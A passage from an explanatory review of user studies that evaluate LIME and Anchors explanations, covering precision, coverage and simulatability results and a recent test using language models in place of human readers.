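| Named snow or the background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is a large change, but no comparison group looked at the pictures twice without explanations, so some students might have noticed the snow just by looking again. The study also had no good classifier, so we can't tell whether the explanations helped students recognise a bad model or would have made them more suspicious of any model.

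Another experiment asked people to choose the better of two classifiers that sorted texts about Christianity and atheism. The worse one scored higher on the standard test data, with 94.0% accuracy against 88.6%, because it used names and email headers that happened to match the labels. On religious and atheist websites, it reached only 57.3%, against 69.0% for the other. Workers recruited online saw explanations for six documents and usually picked the better classifier. They chose correctly more often with LIME's explanations than with the greedy method's, and more often when the documents were carefully selected than when they were random. Every participant saw explanations, so the experiment doesn't measure how well people would have done with the documents alone.

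Workers could also improve the bad classifier. They marked words in LIME's explanations that seemed irrelevant, and the researchers retrained the classifier without those words. After three rounds, which took about 11 minutes in total, it generalised much better to the websites. The workers needed no knowledge of machine learning.

In the 2018 Anchors study, 26 students tried to predict what models would do, first after browsing ten predictions without explanations, then with one explanation and, for tabular data, with two. They could answer "I don't know". Each cell below gives the precision of their answers, their *perceived coverage* (the share of cases they felt able to answer) and the seconds per prediction. In the last two tasks, the model answered questions about a picture.

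| Explanations | Income | Reoffending | Picture 1 | Picture 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% / 79.6% / 29.8 | 83.1% / 63.5% / 35.7 | 61.5% / 39.8% / 18.7 | 68.4% / 30.8% / 13.9 |
| One from LIME | 68.3% / 89.2% / 28.5 | 98.1% / 55.4% / 24.6 | 57.5% / 71.5% / 8.6 | 76.3% / 54.2% / 11.1 |
| One anchor | 100.0% / 43.1% / 13.0 | 97.8% / 24.6% / 14.4 | 93.0% / 31.9% / 5.4 | 98.9% / 27.3% / 3.7 |
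| Two from LIME | 89.9% / 78.5% / 37.8 | 72.9% / 63.1% / 24.4 | – | – |
| Two anchors | 87.4% / 62.3% / 10.5 | 95.8% / 45.4% / 19.2 | – | – |

Students usually had higher precision with anchors than with LIME, and they always answered faster. They were less accurate with LIME than with no explanation on the first picture, and also on the reoffending data after two LIME explanations. On the income data, though, precision was slightly higher with two LIME explanations (89.9%) than with two anchors (87.4%).

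Precision alone favours people who answer only the easy cases. Multiplying it by coverage gives the approximate share of all cases that students predicted correctly. For the income data with two explanations, students predicted 71% of cases correctly with LIME and 54% with anchors, and got about 8% wrong with either. For the reoffending data, they predicted 46% correctly with LIME and 43% with anchors, but got 17% wrong with LIME and only 2% with anchors. Anchors are the better choice when a wrong prediction is worse than an abstention, as is often the case.

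Of the 26 students, 21 preferred anchors, and 24 expected to be more precise with them. The other two expected to do better with LIME but were more precise with anchors.

### Later tests on the same question

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, objected that this design favours narrow rules by letting people skip cases, and that people can score well by guessing the true answer when the model is usually right. In their own tests, they therefore required an answer for every case and used equal numbers of cases that the model got right and wrong.

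They measured *simulatability*, which is how well a person can predict a model's output on new inputs, in two ways:

- In the forward test, people studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output on new cases. They studied the same examples again with explanations and repeated the predictions.
- In the counterfactual test, people saw an input and the model's output, then predicted its output for an edited version. They did this first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one.

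Any gain in the second round should come from the explanations, apart from the effects of practice. The study collected 2,166 responses from trained undergraduates. Accuracy without explanations averaged 62.7% on film reviews and 70.7% on income data. The table shows the change in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals:

| | Film reviews | Income data |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 (−8.6 to 10.6) | +11.3 (2.4 to 20.1) |
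| Anchors | +1.7 (−7.7 to 11.1) | +5.0 (−3.6 to 13.6) |

Only LIME on the income data showed a clear gain (*p* = 0.014). Even that deserves caution, because the study made ten such comparisons of methods and datasets, and a standard correction would raise the *p*-value to 0.14. The intervals are wide enough that Anchors could have helped by ten points or not at all. These results undermine the claim that either method reliably helps people predict a text classifier's output, but they don't show that LIME is better than Anchors.

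Explanations from both methods can fail to show how a model will respond to an edited input. One model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and the anchor was "bittersweet". Replacing that word with "teary" switched the prediction to negative. The anchor no longer applied, so it gave no information about the new prediction. LIME had given five words tiny weights and attributed most of the original prediction to the surrogate's intercept, which gave no reason to expect a change. Only 7 of the 13 responses people gave after seeing an explanation from one of the methods in the study predicted the switch.

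People also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed the model's reasons. LIME averaged 4.8 on text and 5.4 on tabular data, among the highest scores. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people predicted the model's behavior better after seeing explanations they had rated highly. A developer who relies on satisfaction surveys could therefore choose a highly rated method that doesn't help users predict the model's behavior.

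*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) tested whether a trained program could predict the outcome of such studies. It gave the program the same information that people had in the forward test. After 16 training examples, the program's accuracy was 94.2% with LIME, 89.2% with anchors and 82.3% without explanations. People scored 81.9%, 75.8% and 70.7%. Both did best with LIME and worst without explanations, which suggests that simulations can help researchers decide what to test on people. But with more training, the program reached 100% with LIME, so its accuracy indicates how much information an explanation contains, and people extract less than that.

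Menon and colleagues obtained much worse results for both methods with 23 online workers, also on income data. They recorded how workers' predictions changed after seeing explanations:

| Explanation | Predictions improved | Predictions worsened |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 15% | 38% |
| Anchors | 19% | 31% |
| MaNtLE | 46% | 19% |

They were testing their own method against its rivals, so their result calls for caution. Who took part may also partly explain why it differs from Hase and Bansal's. Hase and Bansal chose undergraduates with some background in computer science or statistics, because the explanations involve probabilities, and screened them for understanding. In a separate survey by Menon and colleagues, people struggled to understand LIME's scores, so a list of weights may confuse readers without training even if it helps those who have it.

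### Language models in place of human readers

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers now use a language model in place of the human reader. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with several kinds of explanation, including LIME. The language models received examples of a text classifier's predictions, with or without explanations, and predicted its output on new texts.

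Three of the four language models gained slightly from the explanations, and the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, did worse with them. The small gains may be weak evidence about the explanations, because the language models could often do the task without them. When they saw only the class names and the text, with no examples of the classifier's behaviour, they still matched its predictions more than 70% of the time on several datasets.

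That figure is higher than it seems, because the classifier was wrong on half of the test texts and always giving the true label would score only 50%. To reach 70%, a language model has to share at least 40% of the classifier's errors, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. The language models were apparently solving the original task and making many of the same mistakes as the classifier. Telling them explicitly to imitate the classifier generally made their predictions worse.

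Hiding the class names creates a different problem, because an explanation can then improve the score just by revealing what "Class 0" and "Class 1" mean. Poché and colleagues showed this with a sham explanation that named the predicted class. It beat all the real concept-based explanations, although it contained no information about how the classifier worked. They recommend including such a sham in every test with hidden names, and using more cases in which the classifier is wrong.

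Language models are therefore a poor substitute for new experiments with people. The latest human prediction test described above is from 2023, though more recent ones may exist.

### Do readable perturbations help?

None of these experiments directly tests whether perturbations need to use readable features. A direct test would keep the model and the explanation method the same and vary only the features that the method perturbs. For example, one group could see a list of words that LIME produced by deleting words. Another could see a list in the same format that LIME produced by changing the numbers in the embeddings and adding up the effects for each word. If the first group predicted the model's output on new reviews better, that would support the use of readable features.

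The Pyreal study by Zytek and colleagues compared readable features with model-ready ones. But Pyreal translates an explanation after the method has finished, so the study varied what people saw, not how the method perturbed the data. Its designers also had a different reader in mind, someone who wants to learn about house prices, for example, but isn't interested in how the model works.

The comparison of SAM's segments with colour-based superpixels changed the components while keeping LIME fixed, but every version used visible patches of the photograph, so the comparison included no components that people can't understand. Participants only rated the explanations and did not have to predict anything. Hase and Bansal's results give little reason to treat high ratings as a sign of understanding.
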